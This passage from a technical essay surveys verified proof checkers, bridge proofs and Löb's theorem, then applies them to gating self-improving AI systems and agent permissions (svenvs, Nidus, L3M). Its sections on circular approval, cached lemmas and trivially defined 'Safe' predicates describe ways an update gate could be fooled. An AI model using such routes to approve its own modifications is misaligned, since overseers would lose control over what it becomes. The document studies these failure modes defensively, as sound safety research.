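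Carneiro's later version of *Lean4Lean*, in the TYPES 2025 proceedings, proves parts of the checker correct. It also reports that the work exposed one soundness bug in Lean's kernel, which has since been fixed. The largest remaining gap in the theory is the treatment of inductive types. A 2026 talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, reported that large parts of the checker had been verified and that some problems in the theory remained open.

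Recent bugs in Lean's kernel show why this gap matters. Lean's developers heard of no soundness bugs in the Lean 3 kernel, but Lean 4 added features for speed and convenience that introduced some. *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes in version 4.33.0, from August 2026. It describes five as fixes for soundness problems and a sixth as a fix for a possible one. Some of these problems arose only if a malicious program ran in the same process as Lean. But two could also affect comparator, a tool for checking exported proofs, unless the user also ran a separate checker such as nanoda.

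At least two of the five problems involved nested inductive types, in which a type appears inside another type in its own definition, such as a tree whose nodes contain lists of trees. These types are among the features that Lean4Lean's theory does not yet cover. The release notes do not credit Lean4Lean with finding any of the five.

Lean4Lean follows the C++ kernel closely, and Carneiro reports that most of the bugs and oddities he found appear in both. A proof about Lean4Lean is therefore good evidence about the C++ kernel too, but the similarity makes the two less useful as checks on each other. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) still listed the C++ kernel as the reference version and Lean4Lean as one of several alternatives. Carneiro (2025) wrote that the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, decides whether to ship his kernel with it.

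### Metamath Zero

Carneiro intends to prove that Metamath Zero, his small self-certifying verifier, is faithful, meaning that if its binary accepts a file, the claims in the file follow from the stated axioms. The logic he chose for the proof is equivalent to Peano arithmetic, which is far weaker than the logics of Coq or Lean.

His 2019 paper formally described x86 instructions and Linux system calls, which such a proof requires, and presented the self-verified binary as the project's goal. In 2024 he named Metamath Zero among the systems for which self-verification "has been done". But that list also includes Harrison's work, which left out definitions, so being on it does not mean the proof of the binary is complete.

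### What Paulson and Harrison disagree about

Harrison introduced his two results by explaining that proving "the consistency of a proof checker" requires a logic that in some respects goes beyond the checker's own. Paulson calls this potentially misleading, because it has led to the mistaken view that nobody can verify a proof checker in its own logic.

Paulson thinks the people who build a checker should prove that its code follows the logic's rules, by showing that each operation on the program's data corresponds to a correct logical step. He leaves it to logicians to decide whether the rules themselves are right, and he considers Gödel's theorems irrelevant to the proof about the code.

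Harrison and Paulson do not disagree about the mathematics. Harrison's sentence is about consistency, and it is correct. Faithfulness is a different claim, as Paulson says, and a logic can prove it about its own checker. Paulson's proposal uses "verify" in a different sense from the view he rejects. In 2021, Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf carried out the kind of proof he recommends when they verified a checker for Isabelle's underlying logic in Isabelle/HOL.

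Paulson's claim that Gödel is irrelevant needs one qualification. If a proof of faithfulness must also show that the checker always finishes, it may need normalization, and Gödel's theorem then becomes relevant for Coq's full logic. MetaCoq has this problem, but Lean4Lean avoids it by letting the checker stop without a result.

Paulson would compare the code with the formal rules, but Harrison thinks it is more valuable to compare it with a semantics, an account of what formulas mean. His reason is that even an abstract description of the rules is complicated. Substitution, for example, has to avoid confusing variables, and it is easy to make a mistake when writing down how. He accepts that the abstract rules might be a useful intermediate step.

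The faulty definition rule in early HOL supports Harrison here. One could prove that a checker implementing the rule exactly as written was faithful, even though the checker could also prove that 0 = 1. An attempt to prove the rule sound would fail, even for HOL without the axiom of infinity, because the contradiction does not use that axiom. One can therefore find many errors in the rules without assuming anything stronger than ordinary HOL.

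Paulson also objects that most consistency proofs more or less assume their conclusion. Someone who distrusts HOL is indeed unlikely to trust axiom I, but such a proof can still expose an error in a particular rule. Harrison says his practical worries were about variable renaming, and Paulson also thinks renaming should be the focus.

The F* typechecker showed that a proof of faithfulness is enough when only the code changes, but that new rules also need a proof of soundness. Kumar and colleagues gave both proofs for HOL.

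| Project | Claim | Proved in | Extra assumption | Left out or still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison, first proof | HOL without infinity is consistent | HOL Light | None | Definitions, details of OCaml, HOL Light |
| Harrison, second proof | HOL is consistent | HOL Light plus axiom I | Axiom I | Definitions, details of OCaml, HOL Light |
| Benzmüller and Kirchner | The rules of a simpler HOL are consistent | Isabelle/HOL | None without infinity; a set-theoretic universe with it | Checker code, Isabelle/HOL |
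| *Candle* | Every exported fact is valid in HOL | HOL4 | A set-theoretic universe | HOL4, processor description, hardware |
| Coq in Coq (1997) | Checker for the Calculus of Constructions is correct | Coq | None | Inductive types, universe hierarchy, Coq |
| MetaCoq | Checker accepts exactly the well-typed programs | Coq | Normalization, correct guard checker | Some Coq features, Coq |
| *Martin-Löf à la Coq* | Checker for a type theory with one universe is correct | Coq | None | Most of Coq's own features, Coq |
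| Lean4Lean | Parts of the checker follow Lean's rules | Lean | Some properties of typing not yet proved | Specification of inductive types, rest of the checker, Lean |
| Metamath Zero (goal) | Binary accepts only what follows from the stated axioms | Logic equivalent to Peano arithmetic | None intended | Description of x86 and Linux, hardware |

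## Replacing a checker by a proof the old checker accepts

A logic can often prove that a checker follows the logic's rules, even though it cannot prove that whatever the checker accepts is true. This suggests a workable update rule in which the old checker approves a new one after accepting a proof that the new one accepts only what the old logic can prove. A certified F* typechecker can approve a rewritten version of itself in this way. Under one assumption about the logic, such replacements can continue indefinitely without any new checker accepting something that the original logic does not prove.

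### The bridge formula

Let C be a faithful checker for a theory T, and let C′ be a proposed replacement. Write Acc′(φ) for "C′ accepts some purported proof of φ". The bridge formula for C′ is:

- For every formula φ, if Acc′(φ), then □φ.

As before, □φ means that φ has a proof in T. A bridge proof is a proof of this formula that the old checker accepts. "Bridge proof" is a descriptive name rather than an established term.

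The rule that Löb's theorem excludes would require T to prove Acc′(φ) → φ for every φ. The conclusion of the bridge formula is only □φ, from which a person who trusts T can infer φ.

C′ can use different rules and a different proof format from T's. It could read compressed proofs, or treat a file as a list of hints. The "proof" could also be a time limit, with C′ running an automatic search for that long and accepting φ if the search succeeds. All of these are acceptable if T proves that C′ accepts φ only when φ has an ordinary T-proof.

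Like any rule that requires proofs, this one excludes some harmless replacements. Let T be PA, and suppose that C′ behaves like C, except that before checking a file it searches all proofs in the set theory ZF that are no longer than the file. If it finds a contradiction, it accepts whatever formula it was given. If ZF is consistent, C′ never finds one and always gives the same answers as C.

PA nevertheless cannot prove the bridge formula for C′. If ZF is inconsistent, C′ accepts 0 = 1, so a PA-proof of the formula would yield a PA-proof that if ZF is inconsistent, PA is too. ZF can reproduce any PA-proof, so it would also prove this implication. Since ZF already proves that PA is consistent, it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if ZF is consistent.

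If C′ searched for a contradiction in PA instead, PA could prove the bridge formula. A contradiction in PA would give every formula a PA-proof, so C′ would still accept only formulas that PA proves.

### Why a chain of replacements stays faithful

Let C₀ be a faithful checker for T, and suppose that each checker Cₙ accepts a bridge proof for its replacement, Cₙ₊₁. Suppose also that T is Σ1-sound, meaning that whenever T proves that a finite object with a checkable property exists, such an object does exist. Then every checker in the series is faithful to T.

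The proof is by induction. C₀ is faithful by assumption. Now suppose that Cₙ is faithful.

1. Cₙ accepted a proof of the bridge formula for Cₙ₊₁. Since Cₙ is faithful, T proves that formula.
2. Suppose that Cₙ₊₁ accepts some file as a proof of φ. This is a finite computation, so T can reproduce it and prove that Cₙ₊₁ accepts φ.
3. From lines 1 and 2, T proves □φ.
4. □φ claims that a finite object exists, namely a T-proof of φ. Since T is Σ1-sound, there really is such a proof.

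Cₙ₊₁ is therefore faithful too, so no checker in the series accepts a formula that T does not prove. If T is sound, every formula the checkers accept is true.

Every bridge formula refers to the same theory T, and the same assumption about T covers every replacement, however many there are. These checkers therefore do not need a weaker logic at each step, unlike the agents that practise descending trust.

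#### Why consistency is not enough

Line 4 would fail for U, the consistent theory described earlier that proves its own inconsistency. U proves that every formula has a U-proof, so it proves the bridge formula for every program, including one that accepts everything. A faithful checker for U would accept the bridge proof for that program, and the program would then replace the checker and accept 0 = 1, which U does not prove.

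If T is consistent, it cannot prove its own Σ1-soundness. Σ1-soundness implies that T does not prove the false equation 0 = 1, so a proof of Σ1-soundness in T would yield a proof of Con(T) in T.

T also cannot prove in advance that the update rule is safe for every candidate. Let E be the program that accepts everything. Its bridge formula expresses that T proves every formula, in other words that T is inconsistent. To prove the rule safe, T would have to prove that E's bridge formula is true if it has a T-proof. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove the bridge formula itself, and therefore its own inconsistency, which is impossible if T is Σ1-sound.

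The rule therefore does not remove the Löbian obstacle for a system that must justify its own future updates. The induction is an argument that someone outside the chain can make if they already trust T.

#### Supplying a translator

A developer can reduce the required assumption to consistency by supplying a translator g, a program that turns each file C′ accepts into an ordinary T-proof. The bridge proof must then establish a more specific claim:

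- For every formula φ and file p, if C′ accepts p as a proof of φ, then g(p) is a T-proof of φ.

Suppose that C′ accepts p but g(p) is not a T-proof of φ. T can prove both facts by computation, and together they contradict the claim already proved in T. This cannot happen if T is consistent and g finishes whenever C′ accepts a file.

U no longer causes a problem. To approve the program that accepts everything, U would have to prove that some particular string is a U-proof of 0 = 1, which it can refute by checking the string. The developer only has to write the translator and prove that it works, not run it each time C′ accepts a proof.

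### How circular approval breaks the rule

The induction works only if the checker that accepts a bridge proof is already known to be faithful. Approval must therefore be acyclic, meaning that no checker is used, directly or through other checkers, to establish the bridge proof that justifies installing it.

The update rule must require the old checker to accept the bridge proof. If acceptance by any checker were enough, the program E could approve its own installation. E accepts an empty file as a proof of its bridge formula, even though that formula is false if T is consistent.

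A ban on direct self-approval would not be enough. Let F behave like C₀, except that it also accepts E's bridge formula. E accepts F's bridge formula too, so the two programs can approve each other even though C₀ has accepted neither. To prevent this, we can number the checkers in the order of installation and require that a lower-numbered checker accept each new checker's bridge proof.

A cycle can also pass through stored results. Many proof checkers keep a library of accepted theorems, which later proofs can cite without proving them again. Suppose a developer saves results from a trial of E in the library C₀ uses. C₀ would then accept a one-line proof that cites E's bridge formula. The installation log would show an approval by C₀, even though only E had accepted the claim. The condition must therefore cover every lemma that a bridge proof relies on.

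Anyone may find the proof. Even an untrusted program such as E can write a bridge proof for itself, as long as C₀ checks all of it.

Two logics also cannot escape Gödel's theorem by vouching for each other's consistency. Suppose that S and T both contain enough arithmetic, that T proves Con(S), and that S proves Con(T). T can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that T is inconsistent.
2. S can check the proof of a contradiction in T, so S proves that T is inconsistent.
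3. S also proves Con(T), so S is inconsistent.
4. This contradicts Con(S), so T is consistent.

T proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. The same argument with S and T swapped shows that S is inconsistent too.

### Milawa

The most complete working example of such a chain is Milawa, a theorem prover that Davis describes in his doctoral dissertation, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009). He started with a checker simple enough for people to inspect and used it to verify a more capable one, which he used to verify the next, and so on up to an automated theorem prover. Despite the dissertation's title, he did not rely on the finished prover's verification of itself, which he compared to asking someone "Do you ever lie?"

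Milawa's logic is about recursive functions on numbers, symbols and ordered pairs. Each ordinary function is also a Lisp program, so a user can define a new checker in the logic, prove something about it, and then run it.

*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp. The first 800 lines define the original checker, called Level 1, which accepts only proofs written in the logic's primitive steps. The rest processes commands, including one called "switch" that replaces the current checker.

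Before the kernel executes a switch command, the current checker must have accepted a proof of what Davis calls the fidelity claim. This claim, Milawa's version of the bridge formula, is that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, that formula also has a Level 1 proof.

The claim is about a function in the logic, but the kernel will run a Lisp program. To make sure the two match, the kernel creates the program from the same definition it adds to the logic, and it prevents users from redefining the kernel's own functions. Otherwise, someone could prove the claim about one function and install another.

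#### How Level 2 earns approval

Level 2 adds 26 simple rules. One of them turns a proof of "A or B" into a proof of "B or A". Level 1 has no such rule, but it can reach the same conclusion with two of its own:

1. A or B. This is given.
2. Not-A or A. Level 1 accepts every formula of this form.
3. B or A. The cut rule combines "A or B" with "not-A or C" to give "B or C". Here C is A.

Davis wrote a function that constructs this short derivation from any proof of "A or B". He then proved that its output is a well-formed proof, that it ends in "B or A", and that Level 1 accepts every step. He did the same for the other new rules. Together, these functions translate Level 2 proofs into Level 1 proofs, although the fidelity claim is only that a Level 1 proof exists.

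Davis and Myreen point out that Level 2 did not have to keep the old rules. A checker that rejects everything would have been safe to install, but useless. It would also have ended the series, because it would never accept another bridge proof. The fidelity claim protects against false approvals but does not guarantee that the new checker will accept any proofs.

#### Why there are eleven levels

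Davis first hoped to have Level 1 check a single proof about the whole theorem prover. The prover has 100,000 lines and the trusted checker 1,500, according to Davis's slides for *A "Self-Verifying" Theorem Prover* (2009). A proof about such a large program was too big to construct using only primitive steps, and one intermediate checker did not shorten it enough.

Davis therefore divided the work into ten replacements. Level 1 checked a proof about Level 2, Level 2 checked a proof about Level 3, and so on. Each level had to shorten later proofs substantially, but also be simple enough for the level below to check the proof about it. All the fidelity claims refer to Level 1, so Davis could move rules between levels without changing what he had to prove about the later ones.

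To compare the levels, Davis and Myreen constructed a proof of the same theorem, about a component that evaluates expressions, for each checker. They measured the size of each proof in conses, the ordered pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

| Level | Main additions | Size of proof (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive rules only | Not completed | Not completed |
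| 2 | Basic propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling goals | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Reasoning from assumptions | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | Core algorithm for splitting into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Detailed records of rewriting steps | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Fast unconditional rewriting | 129 | 440 |
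| 10 | Fast conditional rewriting | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining proof methods | 27 | 163 |

An attempt to build a Level 1 proof failed after using more than 25 GB of memory. Between Levels 2 and 11, the proof became about 300 times smaller and the check about 190 times faster. The gains depend on the theorem, and two of the levels made this check slightly slower.

Whenever Level 11 accepts a formula, a Level 1 proof of it exists, although that proof may be too long for any computer to store. Davis could therefore check theorems that had been out of practical reach, but the set of provable theorems stayed the same.

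Myreen and Davis, in a shorter paper also called *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, contrast Milawa with systems such as HOL Light, where every proof must pass through the kernel's primitive steps each time it is run. Milawa can apply a sequence of proof methods as one step because it has already accepted a proof that those methods are faithful. Milawa's own kernel checks the justification for a new checker, whereas the justification for Candle's faster kernel came from HOL4.

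#### An untrusted program found the proofs

Davis planned the proofs in ACL2, an established theorem prover with a similar logic. He then reconstructed them using Milawa's own proof methods, which he had not yet verified. He converted the results into detailed proofs for the lower levels to check, so the process was not circular. If an error in ACL2 or the unverified methods had produced an invalid proof, a lower-level checker would have rejected it.

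The proof about Level 2 involved 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 GB. About four-fifths of these definitions and theorems came from general libraries, not from the new rules. The whole sequence of replacements needed 13,563 theorems and 8.4 GB of proof files.

Davis checked the proofs on 11 combinations of computers, operating systems and Lisp implementations to reduce the chance that a hardware or software fault had affected the result. The fastest run took 19 hours and the slowest 13 days.

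#### The proof about Level 1

The chain is only as reliable as its first checker. Davis thought Level 1 was simple enough for ordinary human review to establish its correctness. He and Magnus Myreen later supplied stronger evidence by verifying the kernel in HOL4. They proved three things:

- Milawa's logic is sound.
- The kernel's source code is faithful to that logic.
- Jitawa, a Lisp system they built to run Milawa, executes the code correctly.

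Jitawa consists of about 8,200 lines of verified machine code, started by a small unverified program. Combining the three results, Davis and Myreen proved that the kernel running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or prints only true formulas as theorems.

Davis and Myreen's HOL4 theorem covers the switch command. They proved that any checker that passes the kernel's test is faithful to the logic, which is the induction step in the argument above. They also proved that the logic is sound, which gives the Σ1-soundness that the induction needs. Milawa's logic could not have proved its own soundness, but HOL4's logic can prove it without the extra set-theoretic assumption that Candle's soundness theorem requires.

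A theorem that allows the program to stop with an error would also hold for a program that always did. Davis and Myreen ruled this out by running the whole sequence of replacements on Jitawa. The run took five days, about eight times as long as on a widely used Lisp system.

They found no bug that let the kernel prove a falsehood, but found two smaller mistakes. One was an omission from a table of functions and the number of inputs each takes. The other let the kernel accept definitions with badly formed parameter lists. Both mistakes also appeared in Davis's dissertation, and many careful readers had missed them. Neither seems to have made Milawa unsound, but they weaken the case for relying on human review alone, even for a checker this small.

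The switch command replaces only the function that checks proofs. The command loop, which decides whether a new checker can be installed, stays the same. Replacing the loop would require a separate argument, because a faulty loop could install a checker without a bridge proof.

### Fixing one deduction system for all later versions

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on verified compilers, proposed in 2026 to apply a similar idea to AI systems that design their successors. Developers would choose one formal deduction system at the start, including its language, proof format and proof-checking algorithm. Every later program would come with a proof in that system, or at least a proof that such a proof exists. Nobody would have to develop a new system or prove it consistent.

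The original checker can directly examine a proof that the developers supply. If they supply only a proof that such a proof exists, they also need the original system to be Σ1-sound, or a translator that can produce the missing proof.

Chlipala suggests self-improving compilers as a test case. A compiler translates programs from one language into another, and it is correct if each translated program behaves like the original. Suppose we prove a compiler correct and then use it to compile its own source code. The resulting compiler behaves like the original, so it is also correct. We can use it to compile the source code again, and by induction every later copy is correct.

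The compiler for CakeML, the language Candle is written in, has already been compiled in this way with a proof of correctness. Chlipala proposes a harder problem, in which the compiler searches a large space of alternative programs in parallel. It could then discover better versions of itself, and the correctness theorem would limit which ones it could use.

A fixed deduction system determines what counts as a proof, but developers must still choose what to prove. Chlipala gives the example of an email server whose specification lets it list a user's messages in any order. The server could use an order that reveals something about another person's inbox and still satisfy the specification. Even if the order were fixed, the server's response time could reveal the same secret. Compiler specifications have this problem too, because they must allow some choice among translations.

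As a remedy, he suggests specifying a set of acceptable behaviours, each safe and fully determined, and letting the system choose one. As with F*, a later version that changes the specification also needs a proof that the new specification guarantees what the old one did.

The choice of deduction system also limits what later versions can establish. If the developers choose PA, no successor, however capable, can rely on a proof that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. They could choose a stronger system, but they would then have to trust its additional assumptions from the start.

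### A project to replace Candle's kernel

The GitHub repository *svenvs*, published in 2026 by an individual developer, emberian, attempts to extend proof-based updates to a running proof checker. The work is unreviewed. An AI system acts through a gate that uses Candle to check proofs about proposed changes, which may include changes to Candle itself.

emberian reports machine-checked proofs of several parts of this process. One theorem covers a modified set of inference rules. Another states that the system can replace its kernel without losing the theorems already in memory if and only if the new kernel is a sound extension of the old one. A further result concerns CakeML's mechanism for loading new code, and states that it leaves the existing code intact.

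The developer also reports a live demonstration in which a program running in Candle added a proven rule to its own code and then used it. This did not change the trusted kernel, which Candle prevents user programs from modifying. To replace the kernel, a separate host program would have to compile the new one, move the existing data across and resume execution. The developer says each step has been proved safe, but nobody has run a live replacement of the kernel or compiler.

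An automated test rechecks the part of the project written purely in HOL4 after every change and confirms that this part contains no "cheat" commands, which tell HOL4 to accept a claim without proof. The test does not rerun the proofs that depend on the full CakeML and Candle systems, or the live demonstrations. Even where the proofs pass, an independent reader would have to confirm that the formal statements mean what the project's description claims.

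The developer says that changes that make the checker more efficient without strengthening its logic need no assumption about Löb's theorem. For a successor with a stronger logic, the project relies on an unproved assumption called `loeb_reflection`. The developer plans to derive it from a large-cardinal assumption, and attributes the delay to a lack of processing power and memory. Deriving it would remove `loeb_reflection` as a separate assumption, but the large-cardinal assumption would remain in the trusted base, as it did for Fallenstein and Kumar.

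## Updates that may move the trusted base in only one direction

Somebody has to find a bridge proof for each new checker, and the proof may be very long, but some updates need much less. If a developer deletes one rule from a checker and changes nothing else, the new version accepts only proofs that the old one would also have accepted.

A monotone update moves the trusted base in only one direction along a stated order. For example, if we order checkers by what they accept, deleting a rule moves a checker down. We have to state the order because the same change can make a system less strict in another respect. If an operating system blocks a program whenever the checker accepts a proof that the program is harmful, deleting a rule makes the checker accept fewer such proofs, so more programs run.

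For a proof checker, an update rule could use any of three orders:

- The new checker accepts only formulas that the old one accepted.
- The new checker may add definitions or proof formats, but it proves no new theorem in the old language.
- The new checker keeps the old axioms and adds others.

### Accepting less

Let C be the old checker and C′ the new one. C′ is a restriction of C if Acc′(φ) → Acc(φ) for every formula φ. In that case, if everything C accepts is true, so is everything C′ accepts. The condition Acc′(φ) → Acc(φ), like the bridge formula, does not involve truth, so Löb's theorem does not stop T from proving it.

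For example, let C′ run C on each file and then reject any file longer than one megabyte. C′ accepts a file only after C has accepted it, so nobody needs a formal proof that this is a restriction. A developer could even take the extra test from an untrusted source, as long as the test runs separately and can only turn an acceptance into a rejection.

The guarantee holds even if C is not faithful. C′ may inherit an unknown bug from C, but any false formula that C′ accepts is one that C would also accept. An update rule based on bridge proofs does not give this guarantee when C is faulty, because C could accept a false claim about C′ and install a worse checker.

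*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a runtime whose self-improvement loop "can only tighten itself". A program checked every case in a bounded model of the runtime to confirm that nothing bypasses the safety gate. The result applies to the real software only to the extent that the model matches it. The developers test this match by comparing the model with recorded runs.

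### Adding definitions but no theorems

T′ is a conservative extension of T if it proves everything T proves, and every theorem of T′ in T's language is already a theorem of T. For example, extend PA with a new symbol d and the axiom d(x) = x + x. To show that this is conservative, take any proof in the extended theory of a formula that does not mention d:

1. Replace every term d(t) in the proof with t + t.
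2. The new axiom becomes x + x = x + x, which PA proves.
3. Any use of induction on a formula containing d becomes a use of induction on a formula about sums, which PA also allows.
4. The other steps remain valid, and the last line has not changed because it never mentioned d.

The result is a PA-proof of the same formula. A program can carry out this replacement, so an old checker could approve the update by accepting a proof that the program always works.

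An axiom that looks like a definition can make a theory inconsistent if it is added without a conservativity proof. Suppose a developer extends PA with a symbol h, for "half", and the axiom h(x) + h(x) = x. Setting x = 1 gives h(1) + h(1) = 1, but PA proves that no number added to itself makes 1, so the extended theory is inconsistent. The developer should have had to prove that every number has a half before adding h, and would have failed.

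Proof assistants enforce conditions of this kind. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach, 2020) lists five updates to a theory in higher-order logic: defining a constant, defining a type, declaring a constant without defining it, declaring a type without defining it, and adding an axiom. The paper calls a series of updates a definitional extension if it adds no axioms. Defining a type requires first proving that it has at least one member, and the property that introduces a constant must follow from an explicit equation.

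Isabelle/HOL also allows overloading, in which one constant has separate definitions for different types. Some of these definitions can be added after the constant is declared, which makes a new kind of contradiction possible. Suppose somebody declares a Boolean constant c without defining it, defines d as c, and later defines c as "not d". Each step looks harmless, but together they make c equivalent to "not c". To prevent this, Isabelle requires that definitions do not overlap and that replacing defined terms with their definitions always terminates.

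Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach proved in HOL4 that higher-order logic with these rules is consistent, using a set-theoretic assumption for the axiom of infinity. They also found two fixable mistakes in an earlier pen-and-paper proof. But consistency is weaker than conservativity. For example, PA + Con(PA) is consistent if PA is sound, but it is not a conservative extension of PA. Their theorem alone would therefore not justify an update rule that requires conservative extensions.

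Conservativity also doesn't guarantee that a new symbol means what its name suggests. A developer could define Safe(a) as 0 = 0. The extension would be conservative, and it would prove Safe(a) for every program a. A system that runs any program a with a proof of Safe(a) would then run every program. Somebody must either read the definition or state the safety requirement in the old language.

#### New rules that shorten proofs

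Developers also add rules to make checking faster. HOL Light's kernel has only one primitive logical symbol, equality, and defines "if … then" and "for all" in terms of it. *A Qualitative Analysis of Kernel Extension for Higher Order Proof Checking* (Wang, 2024) presents a version that treats both as primitive and adds four inference rules for them. The rule for introducing "or" then takes 21 recorded steps instead of 156. Compressed proof files for a standard library shrank to 64% of their former size, and Dedukti, a separate checker, processed the library's translated files in 19 seconds instead of 31.

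HOL Light can already derive the four rules, so making them primitive should add no theorems, but it adds code that must be correct. One of the four is generalisation, which leads to a proof of 1 = 0 if a programmer forgets its side condition. HOL Light builds generalisation from kernel steps, so a mistake in it makes a proof fail, whereas in Wang's version the same mistake could produce a false theorem. Dedukti might not catch a badly stated rule either, because Wang had to declare the four rules there too. Wang acknowledges that soundness becomes harder to guarantee as a kernel gains primitive rules.

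### Adding an axiom

Suppose one developer proposes adding to PA the true axiom that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and another proposes adding the false axiom that some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. PA neither proves nor refutes either axiom, so checking PA-proofs cannot show which one is true.

Both additions keep every old proof valid, which is all this order guarantees. Deciding whether the new theory is sound requires a new judgement about the axiom. Adding a reflection principle also requires such a judgement.

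*climber* obtains the judgement from Lean, and its first example shows how much this depends on Lean's own logic. The starting theory is a small part of intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every claim is either true or false. It cannot prove Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. Lean accepts a proof that the law is sound, and the new theory includes the law. But that proof assumes that every claim is either true or false, so it satisfies anyone who already accepts classical logic but gives an intuitionist no reason to adopt the law.

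### What one-way rules cost

Suppose developers limit proofs to one megabyte, under an update rule that permits only restrictions. A year later, somebody finds a two-megabyte proof that an important program is safe. The rule forbids raising the limit because the checker would then accept something it now rejects, even though the original checker would have accepted the proof.

The developers could avoid this by comparing each new checker with the original one instead of with its predecessor. They could then raise the limit again, and no checker would ever accept more than the original did. But they could also bring back a rule that they had removed because it was faulty. A better policy would exclude faulty rules permanently while allowing developers to reverse precautions such as the length limit. Somebody has to decide which changes are permanent, because both kinds are restrictions under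 the order.

Removing a faulty rule leaves in place the theorems that the checker has already accepted. A library might contain one false lemma whose proof used the rule and 500 theorems that cite the lemma. If the repaired checker accepts stored theorems without rechecking their proofs, it will continue to accept new proofs that use them. It will then still accept falsehoods, even though it accepts nothing that the old checker would have rejected.

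The developers therefore have to recheck the library from the beginning, which is possible only if they kept the proofs. Some of the 500 theorems may be true but need new proofs. The developers also have to recheck any bridge proofs that the faulty checker accepted, because it may have approved a bad successor. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which reports on AI agents that build verified checkers, has a strict rule that default tools and binaries change "only after a full recount". Rechecking a large library can be practical, as Lean4Lean's run on Mathlib showed.

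A series of restrictions, each of them safe, can also leave a checker that accepts almost no useful proofs. Suppose that one useful proof arrives before each update, and that each update makes the checker reject 5% of the useful proofs it would otherwise accept. The expected number of useful proofs it ever accepts is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20, even if the system runs forever.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) builds this concern into its definition of safe self-improvement. The definition requires the total risk over all updates to be finite and the expected number of accepted improvements to be infinite. A gate that rejects every update meets only the risk requirement.

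### Which changes need an outside decision

A system that permits only restrictions and conservative extensions must rely on someone else to add new axioms. It may also need outside help to undo an earlier restriction. If a checker for PA loses its induction rule, the remaining rules cannot derive induction, so restoring it adds theorems just as a new axiom would. If the lost rule was only a shortcut that the remaining rules can reproduce, a bridge proof may be enough to restore it.

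A corrected rule might reject some proofs that the old version accepted and accept others that it rejected. Developers can split such a repair into two updates, deleting the faulty rule immediately and adding the corrected one after review.

The order also needs protection, because a system that could redefine what counts as a restriction could approve any change. The outside decision may come from a person or from a checker with a stronger logic, but the reason for trusting either one must not come from the system that needs approval.

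### A conservative policy for a programming language

Amin (2026) applies a policy of conservative extension to a reflective tower in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, an invited paper at the LICS logic conference. A reflective tower is a stack of interpreters in which each level runs the program below it, and a program can change the level that runs it. Amin requires every change to come with a proof that Lean's kernel accepts.

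In one accepted change, a number at the start of an expression multiplies the numbers after it. The expression (2 3 4) then gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6 and nobody could supply the required proof.

Here, unlike in logic, an update is "conservative" if every call that succeeded before still gives the same result, even if calls that used to fail now succeed. The expression (2 3 4) already belonged to the old language, so giving it a value is more like settling an open question than adding a definition. This is harmless in a programming language, where the value is a convention. It would be a poor policy for a proof checker if a rejected proof counted as a failed call, because replacing the checker with a program that accepts everything would then be a conservative update.

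In *lean-emerald*, namin proves a more precise guarantee for a simplified version of the tower. If a program does not itself modify the tower and succeeds on the original tower, it gives the same value after any series of approved changes. The theorem assumes a gate built from a fixed list of approvals, so it does not cover changes to the gate.

In Amin's design, programs can change the gate's policy, but only through another gate one level up. They cannot change the checker, because Lean's kernel is outside the tower.

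### Rules that must pass their own test

*Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system for controlling software projects in which AI agents write the code. One file holds a project's requirements, design and rules. A typical rule is that every requirement must be linked to a component and a design element. Before saving any change, including a change to the rules, Nidus tests the proposed file against the active rules. It rejects any change that removes or weakens a rule marked immutable.

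Gorinevski proves by a short induction that every saved version satisfies the rules in force at the time, and that the immutable rules from the first version are never lost. As immutable rules accumulate, fewer files are acceptable. In a test, Nidus accepted a new immutable rule, then rejected a requirement that broke the rule and an attempt to remove the rule.

In another experiment, Gorinevski tried to remove 49 elements from a test project, and Nidus blocked 32 of the attempts. It blocked none of the ten attempts to remove a rule, because the rules in that project were not marked immutable. The paper also describes a safeguard that keeps the number of rules from falling, but it evidently did not operate in this test. Counting rules would be weak protection anyway, since somebody could replace a strict rule with one that every file satisfies.

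An immutable rule that is too strict cannot be removed later, so Nidus can first test a proposed rule on earlier versions of the file. If the rule would have rejected those versions, Nidus reports it as over-constrained. The test may still miss conflicts with future work.

The kernel that runs the tests stays fixed, but imported rule libraries can change part of the checker by adding their own evaluators, the functions that decide whether a file satisfies a rule. A faulty evaluator could pass a file that breaks the rule, so Gorinevski assumes that the people who write these libraries are trustworthy.

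### Authority that does not grow

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies a one-way rule to permissions instead of logic. L3M is a system, written in Lean at Amazon, for running AI agents. Each agent has a grant that determines which directories, Git branches and network hosts it may use. When an agent creates another, the new agent's grant must lie within its creator's, and no agent can issue a grant to itself.

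The theorem about the whole tree of agents states that an agent's grant lies within the root agent's grant plus each ancestor's own branches and mail permissions. Without these additions, the claim fails even for the root's direct children, because a child may use its parent's branches, which the parent's stored grant does not list.

An agent can also end up with permissions that its immediate parent lacks. Suppose A may use two directories and gives its child B access to one of them. B then creates C. Later, A can give C access to the other directory, which B still cannot use. The theorem allows this because C's permissions remain within A's. The theorem no longer applies once a human issues a new grant, since humans may widen permissions.

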